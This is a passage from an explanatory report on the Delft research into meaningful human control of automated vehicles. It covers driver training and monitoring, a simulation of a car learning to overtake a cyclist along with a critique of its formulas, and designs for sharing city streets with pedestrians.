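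This is a clear case of the gap in active responsibility. But manufacturers and dealers know what they are selling and meet the buyer, so they could explain it, and a government could require them to.

The examiners also regarded "automation surprise" as a serious safety problem. This happens when a car does something its driver did not know it could do or had forgotten about. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control in heavy motorway traffic may forget to switch it off before the exit. Once no slow car is ahead, the system accelerates towards its set speed on the exit road. To prevent frustration and misunderstanding, the examiners wanted such systems to be intuitive, easy and fun to use.

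The examiners were firmest about monitoring, since watching someone else drive is part of their job. They said that it is very demanding, takes extensive training and is not something everyone could learn. They therefore urged designers not to make monitoring a key task for drivers, and even recommended abolishing SAE levels 3 and 4.

That recommendation does not fit their argument, because drivers have to supervise the car constantly at level 2, not at levels 3 and 4. The examiners' experience is therefore mainly a reason to worry about level 2 cars, which were already on the road in 2018.

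### Whether drivers can learn it

The examiners disagreed about how automation affects basic skills. Some thought a driver who no longer steers and brakes would eventually also fail at special manoeuvres, while others thought drivers would still be able to perform them. They also disagreed about training. One group thought drivers could learn how a highly automated car behaves only through repeated experience, because its decisions come from a "black box". The other thought training could teach drivers step by step to anticipate what the car will do.

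Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a more fundamental disagreement within the group about whether this kind of driver training should exist at all. Some doubted that drivers could learn such tasks and thought that responsibility should not lie with the driver at this point. Others preferred learning by experience. Learning by experience leaves open who is responsible while the driver is inexperienced, which may be the most dangerous period for some drivers.

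The studies that Heikoop and colleagues cite suggest that drivers can learn some of what automation asks of them. Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren found that drivers who were used to adaptive cruise control responded faster to a potentially dangerous situation, but not when the car also steered. Payre, Cestac and Delhomme found that training could reduce excessive trust in a fully automated car. Neither result shows that people can learn to stay alert for hours with nothing to do. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates these abilities, because a course can teach drivers when their car is likely to fail but may not be able to keep them watching for failures.

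Training also has to keep up with the growing number of driver-assistance systems. Heikoop and colleagues noted that Wikipedia listed 36 types in December 2019, compared with 31 in the count they had published earlier that year. They called for a study of whether one course could cover them all.

The project presented its ideas to the organisations that would have to introduce such training. TU Delft lists among the project's output a talk by Tsapi and Vissers on the consequences for driver training and testing, at the CIECA congress in Tbilisi in June 2019. SWOV thinks targeted training could be very helpful but reports that opinions are divided on whether to change formal training and the driving test.

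*Introducing ADAS Evaluation Into a Driving Exam*, a later study, developed an assessment matrix for Dutch examiners to judge whether candidates use driver assistance safely. Experts interviewed for the study asked for simpler licensing protocols, a focus on the competencies that matter most for safety, and more training for examiners.

In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied level 3 automation on the road. Eight professionals who train future examiners drove in real traffic jams in a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. They said their thoughts aloud as they supervised the system and responded to its requests to take over. This gives a much closer view of the driver's task than a discussion does, but people who assess driving for a living are probably more attentive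 than most drivers.

Kim, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026) consulted driving instructors for *Exploring ADAS driver training in driving academies*. This fills a gap in the 2018 discussion, for which the researchers had wanted people who teach driving but recruited examiners. The examiners pointed out that training novices was not their responsibility.

### Personality, interfaces and two self-experiments

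Because people differ in how well they monitor and learn, the behavioural researchers also considered adapting automation and training to the individual. They used the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Santoni de Sio and colleagues summarise the results:

| Study | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on personality and experience | 103 participants | extraverted people tended to report more experience with automated driving |
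| Online questionnaire on personality and trust | 120 participants | people trusted the systems about equally, whatever their personality |
| Review of research on human–machine interfaces | 340 papers | most interfaces gave visual feedback, especially at levels 0 and 3 |
| Two driving-simulator studies | 1 participant each | the planned measurements appeared usable |

The surveys provide very little evidence about driving, because participants reported their own experience and trust and nobody observed them in a car. The first survey gave some support to the stereotype of the rich older man who loves technology, but this concerns who likes or buys such systems, not who uses them safely. The second showed a moderate correlation in which highly conscientious women and women with ordinary levels of neuroticism scored high on trust. Dividing the 120 participants evenly across five traits and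 two sexes would give groups of 12, and with so many possible comparisons, one moderate correlation may well be due to chance. The finding that trust did not depend on personality overall is more useful, though a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect.

The review of interfaces was a master's thesis by Gürses (2020), who sorted the papers into 4 main categories and 21 subcategories. An interface here is whatever the car uses to inform or warn its driver, such as a display, a sound or a vibrating seat. The project's researchers were reassured that research was keeping pace with the technology, and they titled a conference paper "we're not at all behind on schedule". But the synthesis also describes the development of these interfaces as relatively immature and expresses doubt that they can yet inform drivers properly. Both judgements can be true, because the number of papers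 on a subject measures researchers' interest in it, not whether the interfaces work.

The simulator studies were planned as a large experiment in which participants with different personalities would respond to requests to take over while the researchers measured their workload and how well they took control. The pandemic made this impossible, so two master's students, Ebbers and Marfoglia, tested parts of the design on themselves. They found that variation in the time between heartbeats was a useful measure of workload during a take-over, that lane keeping improved with practice over 81 repetitions, and that they could test warnings with different levels of urgency.

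These results can help someone plan the experiment but cannot replace it. A study with one participant cannot compare personalities, and researchers who test themselves know the study's purpose and what results they hope to get. The project therefore ended without evidence that adapting automation to a driver's personality would improve control.

### When drivers do not do what they intend

The synthesis also reports that drivers' intentions do not necessarily match their behaviour, which directly affects tracking. Santoni de Sio and colleagues cite Struik's 2021 Utrecht University thesis, *Driver intentions and ADS behaviour*, for this finding. They call the results preliminary and do not give a sample size or say how large the mismatch was.

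Even so, the mismatch is plausible, and it is a problem for designers, who need evidence of people's reasons to build a car that tracks them. Suppose a driver sincerely intends to keep a safe distance but usually follows the car ahead too closely. If the software learns from his driving, it will copy a habit that he would reject on reflection. If it relies on what he says he wants, it will keep a larger gap, and he may find this annoying and switch the system off. Neither his driving nor what he says is a fully reliable guide to his reasons.

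Researchers who want to test tracking have the same difficulty. They could compare the car's behaviour with what its driver normally does, but a perfect match might only mean that the car has reproduced the driver's mistakes.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues ask why an automated system should satisfy the tracking condition if human drivers do not. The theory requires only that drivers and systems respond reliably to reasons. A driver who sometimes follows too closely can still respond to good reasons, for instance by slowing down in fog, and he remains responsible for his lapses. An automated car can likewise satisfy the condition despite occasional lapses.

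Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's proximity scale also helps with the design problem. The driver's intention to close the gap now is a proximal reason, and his plan to arrive safely is a distal one. A car that puts the plan first, as Lucy's did in the fog, can serve its driver's interests better than he does. But someone still has to decide how often the car may overrule him, and the mismatch suggests that it could do so even on ordinary trips.

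### Later studies of drivers' experience

Researchers at Delft have since turned to studying people who already use partial automation. Suryana's 2026 dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which van Arem and Calvert supervised, includes two studies of users' experiences and a simulator experiment.

One of the user studies compares tracking with drivers' sense of safety and their trust in the car. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* makes the same comparison, using existing interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software. These interviews covered experiences on real roads, which the original project largely lacked. But the interviewers had not designed their questions to assess meaningful human control, and drivers who choose to try unfinished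 software are unlikely to be typical.

The other user study applies criteria for tracking and tracing to Tesla's systems. Tracking failed partly because of the limits of the technology and partly because of bad weather or inadequate roads. Tracing varied with drivers' confidence, how consistently they followed safety procedures, and whether they used Autopilot or the FSD software. Suryana concludes that drivers' experiences of safety, trust, responsibility and readiness to intervene change as they use the car. A fixed number of tasks for each SAE level cannot capture this, because two people in the same level 2 car, or one person on two different days, may be very differently prepared to take over.

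In the simulator, Suryana found that data on behaviour could capture some aspects of tracking during particular interactions between driver and car, but that tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. Two drivers may both keep their eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel, one because she knows that the car can miss a cyclist and that she would have to answer for it, the other because the car beeps at him if he lets go. Their recorded behaviour could be identical until the car makes a mistake, although only the first driver satisfies tracing. Researchers therefore have to ask drivers what they understand, but, as Struik's finding illustrates, the answers will not always predict what drivers do.

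Suryana also defends the proposition that the only way to keep drivers feeling responsible is to make them continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. Dutch doctoral candidates submit such propositions for debate, and this one's "only" is hard to justify from studies of one manufacturer's customers and a simulator. But the proposition does conflict with what the examiners wanted. A system that is easy and fun to use may reassure drivers so much that they stop expecting it to fail. A car that keeps them worried may hold their attention longer, but it would require the sustained vigilance that the examiners thought most people could not learn.

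## A car that learns to overtake a cyclist

Because few drivers can supervise an automated car for hours, human control depends heavily on how the car responds to people's reasons. Software can only respond to reasons that engineers have put into a form it can process. The Delft engineers therefore listed the parts of the driving system that affect control, then wrote equations for a few of them. Their test case was a car that has to decide when to overtake a cyclist.

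### The core components

Calvert and colleagues listed the core components in 2019 for their human-centric framework. They sorted them into vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment, and concentrated on the first two. In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) applied the same categories to a city street where automated cars share the road with human drivers and cyclists and can communicate with the traffic lights.

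| Category | Core components on the city street |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | speedometer and similar sensors; radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors; information from other vehicles and the road; pedals, steering wheel and gears; the automated driving system |
| Driver | condition, such as stress or distraction; perception; thinking and deciding, including goals, plans, reasons and moral understanding |
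| Infrastructure | shape of the road; layout of junctions; sensors in or along the road; traffic lights |
| Environment | weather and other outside influences |

The list helps an analyst follow the chain of control from people to the car's movement and find where it breaks. Suppose a car passes a cyclist too closely. Its camera may have measured the distance wrongly, its software may have allowed too small a gap, or the lane may have been too narrow for any safe pass. The camera's supplier could have known about the first problem, the programmer about the second and the road authority about the third. Calvert and colleagues meant the framework for such people, including manufacturers, software developers and the authorities that license vehicles and drivers.

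The project also used the components to work out what each task demands of the people involved. While reviewing the literature, Santoni de Sio and colleagues found a huge gap in knowledge about how people and automated systems interact in strategic driving tasks, which typically involve people's goals and values. There was much more research on steering, braking and manoeuvres. The equations for the cyclist case had to draw on this uneven research.

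### Turning reasons into variables

Calvert and Mecacci began with two diagrams. The diagram for tracking starts with the people whose reasons might influence the car, from the driver to society. It arranges their reasons by proximity, as on the scale for dual-mode cars, and leads down towards the core components.

The diagram for tracing has one branch for knowledge and capacity and another for moral awareness. Knowledge comes from experience and from training, either formal, such as driving lessons, or informal, such as reading the car's manual. Capacity depends on the kind of task. Moral awareness requires the person in control to know the generally accepted values and accept responsibility for what the car does.

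Equations for everything in the diagrams were not feasible, so Calvert and Mecacci restricted the model to one situation and two reasons:

- safety, a tactical reason: people's general moral intention not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe;
- time, a strategic reason: the driver's intention to complete the route as quickly as possible.

They assumed that the car meets all operational reasons, such as steering accurately during the pass, and that the driver or the designers are aware of their own role. The second assumption removed moral awareness from the equations. This leaves out the half of the tracing condition that designers fell short on in the study of three crashes. The equations also have no variable for the cyclist's own reasons, which count only through the general intention not to endanger or frighten anyone.

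The overall structure is simple:

- MHC = tracking + tracing
- tracking = safety score + time score
- tracing = knowledge × capacity

Calvert and Mecacci multiplied knowledge by capacity because neither is useful without the other. Knowing how to drive does not help a driver who cannot move or give instructions. They added tracking to tracing with equal weights and called this choice arbitrary, since they knew of no evidence for or against it.

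But the theory gives a reason not to add the scores. If tracking and tracing are both necessary for meaningful human control (MHC), their scores should combine in the same way as those for knowledge and capacity. Adding them would let a car that scored 0 for tracing get close to 2 out of 3, because the two tracking scores can each approach 1.

### The safety score

Suppose the car is *x* metres from the cyclist and *y* metres from the centre line of the road, and passes at *v* metres per second. The safety score is then:

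- safety score = (log(*a*₁ × *x* / *v*) + log(*a*₂ × *y* / *v*)) / *b*

Calvert and Mecacci set *a*₁ and *a*₂ to 1 and *b* to 5. They count any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the distance adds the same amount, so an extra 20 centimetres makes much more difference when the car is very close to the cyclist than when it is already well clear.

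The factors *a*₁ and *a*₂ are meant to calibrate the two parts of the formula, but they cannot give the cyclist more weight than the centre line. Since log(*a*₁ × *x* / *v*) equals log(*a*₁) + log(*x* / *v*), changing *a*₁ raises or lowers the score by the same amount at every distance. The safest position by this formula is therefore always exactly halfway between the cyclist and the centre line. To give the cyclist more room, an engineer would have to multiply the whole first logarithm.

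The printed formula also cannot have produced the published results, at least with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. If a car travels at 12 m/s and is 0.6 metres from both the cyclist and the line, each ratio in the formula is 0.6 / 12 = 0.05. With logarithms to base 10, the score is (−1.3 − 1.3) / 5 = −0.52, which counts as 0. The score is positive only if *x* × *y* exceeds *v*², which is impossible in a lane with just over a metre to spare. A car that always scored 0 for safety would never overtake, but the simulated car did. The program must have used other units, other settings or a slightly different formula.

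### Time, knowledge and capacity

The time score has two parts. The first, weighted 0.8, falls as the car takes longer to get past the cyclist, including time spent waiting. The second, weighted 0.2, depends on how close the car is to its desired speed of 12 m/s, or about 43 km/h. A car at 9 m/s gets three quarters of this second part.

Knowledge starts from a base level of 0.4 and approaches 1 as the car meets more cyclists. One parameter determines how fast it rises, but Calvert and Mecacci do not give its value. Capacity depends on how many encounters ended in a conflict, meaning that the cyclist moved into the car's path during the pass:

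- capacity = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × conflicts / encounters)

After 100 encounters, 20 of them with a conflict, the fraction is 0.2, the bracket is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and capacity is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With the chosen parameters, the formula reduces to the share of encounters without a conflict.

This makes the score easy to interpret, but it hardly measures tracing, which concerns what people understand. In the model, the car gains the experience, and the tracing score can rise without anyone learning anything. An engineer who studied the record of conflicts might come to understand the car's limits very well, but the score would be the same if the engineer had never looked at it.

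### One encounter, step by step

The road carries traffic in both directions. The automated car is at SAE level 4, so it decides by itself whether and when to overtake. The cyclist rides ahead at a steady 4 m/s and swerves from side to side.

Calvert and Mecacci subtracted the widths of an average car and a cyclist from the width of a lane, which left 1.2 metres and let them treat both road users as points. The cyclist normally rides 0.5 metres from the kerb and swerves by up to 0.6 metres either way, plus a random amount of up to 0.2 metres. At the furthest point, he takes up all the spare room in the lane. Few real cyclists are this unsteady, but the swerving gives the car something to learn from.

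An encounter goes as follows:

1. The car comes up behind the cyclist. Every tenth of a second, it looks for the passing distance and speed that would give the highest tracking score.
2. It compares the safety score, adjusted for its knowledge and capacity, with the time score and decides whether to overtake.
3. Once it has decided to overtake, it completes the pass without reconsidering, whatever the cyclist does.
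4. Afterwards, the model records whether there was a conflict and updates the car's knowledge and capacity. Each conflict also adds a centimetre to the distance that the car will try to keep in future.

The simulation ran 200 encounters and gave the car 60 seconds for each. To pass, the car must gain 12 metres on the cyclist: 5 for the following distance, 5 for its own length and 2 as a buffer. At 12 m/s it gains 8 metres every second, so the pass takes 1.5 seconds. In that time the car travels 18 metres and the cyclist 6, and the gap the car has committed to may be closing.

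The rule for the decision in step 2 is:

- overtake if 2 × knowledge × capacity × safety score > time score

The 2 balances the two sides and has no physical meaning. A low time score makes overtaking more likely, because it means that the car is failing the driver's wish to get on. Suppose the time score is 0.9 when the car reaches the cyclist and has dropped to 0.6 a few seconds later. The rule then asks for the following safety scores from a new and an experienced car:

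| Car | Knowledge | Capacity | Safety score needed on arrival | Safety score needed after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.5 | 0.8 | more than 1.13, which is impossible | more than 0.75 |
| Experienced | 0.9 | 0.9 | more than 0.56 | more than 0.37 |

The new car has to wait at first, however much room there is. Both cars lower their safety requirement as they wait. The experienced car also accepts a gap that the new car would refuse, which is reasonable if its skill makes the same gap safer. But the experienced car cannot predict how the cyclist will swerve and does not correct itself during the pass, so its experience may reflect little more than luck.

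The rule is also very sensitive to early bad luck. If the first encounter ends in a conflict, capacity falls to 0 and the car cannot decide to overtake the next cyclist.

### What the simulation shows

As the car gained experience, it had fewer conflicts, overtook sooner and scored higher for meaningful human control. Calvert and Mecacci attribute the higher score to combined improvements in safety, time, and knowledge and capacity. They write in their discussion that travel time increased, but this is presumably a mistake, because a longer time would have lowered the score.

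Part of the improvement was certain in advance. Knowledge rises with every encounter, even one that goes badly, and the car aims for a wider gap after each conflict, so it is not surprising that conflicts became rarer.

The simulation shows that engineers can express two human reasons as quantities in a car's decision-making and have the car search for the best trade-off between them. Anyone who thinks the car overtakes too soon can find the number responsible and propose another. This is an advantage over software that has learned to overtake from examples, which contains no such number.

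Calvert and Mecacci say that the case demonstrates a mechanism and does not predict how many conflicts a real car would have, and that nobody should over-analyse the absolute values. They started from arbitrary assumptions and adjusted the parameters until the model was stable. Stability does not establish that the numbers are right, because it has no bearing on how much risk to a cyclist is justified to save the driver a few seconds.

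The simulated car was free to choose its speed but always passed the cyclist at the desired 12 m/s, because distance mattered more than speed in the optimisation. Many careful drivers would slow down beside a swerving cyclist, but the car never learned to do this, which reflects the formulas it was given.

The case also gives no evidence that real traffic would be safer. In the model, a conflict occurs when the distance to the cyclist shrinks to zero, so there would be a collision unless the car took evasive action. The car learns from these conflicts in steps of one centimetre. This is harmless in a computer, but on a public road it would be the trial and error that the 2016 white paper objected to.

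Calvert and Mecacci did not compare their car with one that used another method. They argued that the comparison would be invalid because ordinary risk assessments miss ethical risks that nobody can quantify or observe. This is a fair point about ethics, but the number of conflicts with cyclists is an ordinary measure of safety. They could have counted conflicts for a car with a simple fixed rule, such as never passing within a metre, in the same 200 encounters.

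A better test of tracking would be to change the reasons and see whether the car's behaviour changed with them. The paper mentions that a society might allow more freedom to a driver rushing to the emergency room than to one rushing to work. The model could represent these drivers by weighting time differently for each, but the published results cover only one set of parameters.

### Why societal values stayed out of the equations

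The diagrams include norms, values, moral standards and the law, but Calvert and Mecacci left them out of the equations because of their immense complexity. They thought that describing society's values alone would take extensive research and still capture only a small part of reality. Santoni de Sio and colleagues add that some connections are so poorly understood that engineers cannot even make a reasonable assumption about them. Their example is the influence of society's values on how much risk people find acceptable, and how this changes over time.

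Measurement is also a problem. People can at best agree on the strength of a value, and their agreement may not last, so assigning a number requires either an arbitrary choice or a psychological survey. Calvert and Mecacci aim only for comparisons, such as whether one person is more aware of their moral role than another, or whether a car is under more human control than before. They do not think anyone could define a theoretical maximum.

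Even comparisons can mislead when the model adds the scores together. If the safety score falls by 0.2 while the tracing score rises by 0.3, the total rises by 0.1, and the car counts as under more human control although it passes cyclists less safely. A designer would need to look at each score separately.

The larger difficulty is that society's values still enter the model. The safety formula treats the cyclist and the centre line alike, but how much room each should get is a question of values. The 2 in the decision rule helps determine how much danger a driver's hurry can justify. The modellers treated these choices as technical and made them without anyone who could speak for cyclists or the public.

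Some of what they excluded would not have been so hard to include. Where the law sets a minimum distance for passing cyclists, a societal value is already expressed as a number. The car could treat that distance as a condition that no gain in time can outweigh, much as Lucy's imagined car let a more distal reason exclude a more proximal one. This would not capture everything society thinks about cyclists, but it would prevent the car from trading away the most important limit.

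### Suryana's work on reasons in everyday traffic

Suryana, whose dissertation also covers drivers' experience of partial automation, returned to this problem with funding from an Indonesian scholarship agency. He started from the view that automated vehicles can seem overly cautious, rigid or counter-intuitive, which undermines trust in them. He thought that existing methods lacked a principled account of why a car should behave a certain way in a given situation. His research on the car's decisions has three parts: finding out which reasons matter, building them into the control software, and using them to choose between possible paths.

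Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles to find the reasons. They named reasons at every level, from society's norms and the purpose of the trip to single manoeuvres and the operation of the car. Several reasons often applied at once, and their importance depended on the situation. Suryana concluded that engineers should not treat them as fixed values or as separate penalties to add up. If he is right, constant weights like those in the 2020 cyclist model are too crude.

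A related paper, *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), reports what experts said about a car behind a cyclist. Those who expected it to overtake mostly mentioned efficiency, the rules on overtaking, and the possibility that the driver would take over. One said that roads are designed for speeds higher than a cyclist's, so drivers would find it uncomfortable to go so slowly. Another thought overtaking was acceptable if the opposite lane was empty.

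Five experts described the driver taking control to overtake, in one case to get to work on time. The 2020 model has no such driver, because the car makes every decision. If the experts are right, a car that waits may protect the cyclist less than its designers expect, because an impatient driver may take the wheel and pass anyway. Designers would have to consider how long drivers will wait, as well as which gap is safe.

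However, these answers are mostly predictions of what drivers would do. A driver would probably overtake to get to work on time, but that reason explains his behaviour without justifying it. Veluwenkamp's distinction between motivating and normative reasons applies here. If an engineer designed a car to treat the experts' expectations as reasons to follow, the car might reproduce the impatience of ordinary drivers.

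Suryana used human-factors research to translate reasons into a form that a computer can process. He put them in a supervisory layer that works alongside the car's existing planning and control software. The layer evaluates the car's behaviour against the reasons and adjusts it. This is more practical than a model with its own decision rule because manufacturers would not have to design a new controller. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) presents the approach and cites the 2020 model.

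The third part concerns trajectories, the paths a car could follow over the next few seconds. The method scores each trajectory on each reason, combines the scores for the different people involved, applies a function for the balance between them, and selects a trajectory from the final scores. Suryana tried this on an overtaking scenario too. Unlike the 2020 model, the method treats the people whose reasons count as separate agents, so an engineer can see which people a trajectory serves.

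The balance between people matters because a simple sum can favour one of them at the expense of another. Suppose a fast, close pass scores 1.0 for the driver and 0.3 for the cyclist, while a slower pass with more room scores 0.6 for each. The sums are 1.3 and 1.2, so the car would choose the close pass. If the car subtracted half the difference between the two people's scores, the close pass would drop to 0.95, and the car would choose the slower one. Someone has to decide how large that deduction should be, and if it were small enough, the car would choose the close pass again.

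Suryana regards the result as a practical way to make cars respond to reasons while they drive, and as a tool for explaining why a car preferred one path to another. The explanation is more secure because it does not depend on having the right weights. Evidence about real encounters could improve the weights. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* and *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) both cite a controlled field test of an automated vehicle and a cyclist, which is the kind of data the 2020 model lacked. A field test can establish how close a car came and how people reacted, but it cannot determine how much inconvenience to a driver is justified by a cyclist's peace of mind.

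In one of the propositions accompanying the dissertation, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. This agrees with the 2020 view that such control has no maximum. Another proposition holds that a car must track reasons at every stage, from perception and prediction to evaluation and control. A method that only compares trajectories relies on what the car has detected, so if the sensors miss the cyclist, even a dangerously close pass will score well for safety.

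## Mixed city traffic and remotely supervised pods

The simulated car met one cyclist at a time, and the cyclist did not react to it. On a real city street, people watch an approaching car, guess what it will do and act on that guess. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, asked how automated cars should share such streets with pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. Their paper is conceptual and has one worked example.

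### Why people and automated cars misread each other

A pedestrian who wants to cross away from a zebra crossing looks for cues that the next car will slow down. She can read them because she knows how people drive. Automated cars drive differently from people, and cars of different makes and levels of automation are likely to differ from one another. Mecacci and colleagues expect that road users would have to learn separately how each kind behaves, which is a heavy mental load. The cars' software also has trouble predicting pedestrians and cyclists, because they move more freely than cars do.

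There is some evidence of such misunderstandings between drivers. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) reports that other drivers regularly ran into the back of Google's original self-driving cars when these were stopped or barely moving. In a workshop described in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025), 11 experts from research, industry and government thought that automated cars' rigid rule-following and slow decisions could confuse human drivers and cause rear-end collisions and lane-changing conflicts. This is informed opinion and is not backed by accident figures.

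Misunderstandings also make it harder to assign blame. A pedestrian may believe that automated cars always stop, then step in front of one that doesn't. Mecacci and colleagues argue that road users are less to blame if they had no fair opportunity to meet their obligations. A pedestrian who correctly expects a car to brake can take advantage of this by walking into the road wherever she likes or holding up traffic on purpose.

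### Three strategies and their costs

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids had discussed three strategies for coordinating automated and human-driven cars in 2020. Mecacci and colleagues applied them to pedestrians and cyclists as well and listed the values that each one harms:

| Strategy | Examples | Values harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation: automated cars drive more like people | exceeding a speed limit that most drivers ignore; revving at someone who loiters on a crossing | safety, democracy, accountability and responsibility |
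| Lawfulness: people behave more like automated cars | speed limiters and alcohol interlocks in cars; wearable devices that buzz to warn pedestrians | autonomy, dignity, freedom, justice, privacy |
| Operational control: the driver takes over in difficult situations | the car drives itself until it reaches a confusing junction | innovation, safety, productivity and leisure |

Imitating human drivers would make automated cars easier to predict, but the cars would routinely break traffic rules that have democratic backing. Their designers would in effect be changing the law without authority. Human drivers also break rules, sometimes rightly, as when they swerve over a solid line to avoid a collision. But a judge can ask them to justify themselves, and it is doubtful whether a machine could answer for its choice in the same way. Cars that learn from human drivers may also behave unpredictably,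 which would defeat the purpose of imitation.

Lawfulness avoids this problem by restricting people instead. Pedestrians and cyclists had no say in the arrival of automated cars, so it seems unfair to make them give up safety or freedom for the benefit of the cars' users. The wearable devices would probably have to be compulsory to work well, and pedestrians could then hardly refuse to share their movement data.

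Keeping a driver in reserve brings back the slow and unreliable takeovers described in earlier sections. Manufacturers could also use contracts to shift responsibility onto drivers. And drivers who must stay ready cannot rest or work during the journey.

### Costs as failures of control

Mecacci and colleagues argue that these drawbacks all arise because the strategies leave some part of the traffic system without enough meaningful human control (MHC) or give control to the wrong people. They count designers and regulators as part of the traffic system, along with road users, vehicles and infrastructure.

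The discussion of imitation compares the car with a human driver who is justified in breaking a rule. Such a driver must face a substantial risk that no legal action would avoid, break the rule no more seriously than the risk requires, and be able and willing to explain the decision afterwards. A car that speeds because most drivers do is not responding to such reasons. Making cars obey the law moves control over people's conduct from the people themselves to the state or the designers of the devices. The remaining strategy gives drivers operational control, but this may fall short of meaningful human control if they cannot use it well.

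The argument works well for accountability and freedom. It is less convincing for leisure, since a driver who has to watch the road loses free time rather than control. It needs an extra premise for democracy. Suppose designers deliberately program cars to speed, know the risks and accept responsibility for them. The cars follow the designers' reasons, and the designers understand their own role, so the arrangement could satisfy both tracking and tracing. The objection is that the designers have no right to this control. That is a failure of MHC only if we first decide that the legislator's reasons are the relevant ones.

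### Who controls the zebra crossing

As an alternative, Mecacci and colleagues propose "designing for MHC", which they illustrate with a zebra crossing on a city street. Partially automated cars use the street alongside ordinary ones. The people who influence what happens there occupy four levels:

- level 4: the road authority, which represents the law and society's values;
- level 3: the designers of the cars;
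- level 2: the cars' drivers and passengers;
- level 1: pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

The system should follow the lowest level whose reasons are compatible with those of all the levels above it. A higher level counts only if its reasons are compatible with those of the levels above it. The rule resembles the one for Lucy's and John's cars, but it covers several people's reasons. Pedestrians and drivers are about equally proximal to what happens at the crossing, but the paper puts pedestrians at the bottom as a moral choice, to promote the interests of people who are more vulnerable and suffer more when they lack control.

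Normally, a pedestrian crosses lawfully and the approaching driver is content to stop. Everyone's reasons favour stopping, so control is exercised at all four levels at once. The pedestrian's decision to cross determines what the car does now, while the designers and the road authority exert control through the software and the law.

If the driver tries to drive on, the car rejects his attempt and waits for the pedestrian, because his wish conflicts with the law. He has lost control of the car, but the pedestrian, the designers and the authority still have control.

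The result changes if the pedestrian stands on the crossing to block the traffic. Her wish then conflicts with the law, so the decision passes to the driver at level 2. He can honk, take the wheel and steer carefully around her, or leave the car to its programmed behaviour. He cannot choose to hit her, because the car still follows the level 4 requirement to protect her.

Everyone whose reasons the system follows should also satisfy the tracing condition. Mecacci and colleagues say that designers should make sure the system never responds to people who don't satisfy it, but they leave it to empirical research whether pedestrians can. They suggest educating pedestrians and cyclists for mixed traffic, and regard this as an expected burden of sharing control more widely. They objected to lawfulness because of a similar burden, since there too pedestrians would have to adapt to cars they did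 not ask for.

A six-year-old at the crossing would not meet the standard. The car should still stop for her because the law requires it, but then the legislator rather than the child is in control. This outcome is sensible, and it means her safety depends on level 4, whatever priority the system gives to level 1.

### Whether the theory finds a better strategy

The example does improve on a general policy of handing difficult situations to the driver. When the pedestrian blocks the road, the driver takes over a car that has already stopped, so he has time to look around and decide. He might not have that time if the car were moving fast.

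Otherwise, the example mostly combines the existing strategies. The car makes the reckless driver obey the law, while the driver facing an obstructive pedestrian gets operational control or can honk as people do now. Mecacci and colleagues accept that their approach produces a mixture of strategies, but claim that it also reduces their drawbacks. They point out that giving control to pedestrians takes none away from others as long as everyone's interests are aligned. But trade-offs arise mainly when interests conflict, and the system then has to withdraw control from somebody.

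The rule also works poorly in conflicts where nobody is breaking the law. Suppose people have to walk in the roadway of a street with a 30 km/h limit. A pedestrian wants cars to pass at 20 km/h, and a driver wants to do 30. According to the paper, the system does not uphold reasons that conflict with reasons at any higher level. The driver is one level above the pedestrian, so his preference prevails, even though the ranking was meant to favour her.

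They consider the opposite objection, that pedestrians always have an interest in slower cars, so drivers would have no freedom over their speed. They reply that people value other things besides safety, and that the system could permit some speeding where the risk is low. But speeding conflicts with the law at level 4, so the rule excludes it unless the road authority changes the limit or allows exceptions. If the designers allowed speeding on their own, the democratic objection to imitation would apply to them too.

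The theory therefore doesn't select a strategy by itself. Mecacci and colleagues describe it as agnostic about which values are at stake and which should come first. They admit that some harm to values will remain, and they chose separately to favour pedestrians. The theory is more useful for rejecting designs. If a manufacturer wants its cars to imitate speeding drivers, a regulator can ask who authorised this, who understands the consequences and who will answer for them. Choosing between two designs that pass this test requires deciding whose interests come first, and the zebra crossing example depends on someone having already decided this.

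It also assumes that the system can detect when someone has stopped responding to other people's reasons. A pedestrian who is blocking traffic may look much like one who is searching for her keys. Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave it to further research, but expect that clever physical design could do much to address it without human-level AI. A barrier that keeps people from stepping into the road at the wrong place would still not help the system determine why someone is standing on the crossing.

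### What became of the pods

Pods, small driverless vehicles, were one of the project's three announced use cases but received much less attention. TU Delft called them autonomous vehicles in its announcement and remotely controlled on another page. In the 2022 synthesis, Santoni de Sio and colleagues described pods that a computer controls and a person monitors continuously, possibly from a distance. The difference matters because a remote controller steers the pod, whereas a supervisor mostly watches it drive.

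TU Delft's publication list for the project includes papers on truck platoons and dual-mode vehicles but none devoted to pods or remote supervision. The list ends in 2020, so it omits later work such as the mixed-traffic paper, but the synthesis does not report a pod study either. Santoni de Sio and colleagues considered supervised pods one of two realistic steps towards automated driving in the next 10 to 15 years, yet they listed remotely supervised level 4 automation among the applications for future research. They did not explain why the project had not studied it.

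### What tracking and tracing would require of a supervisor

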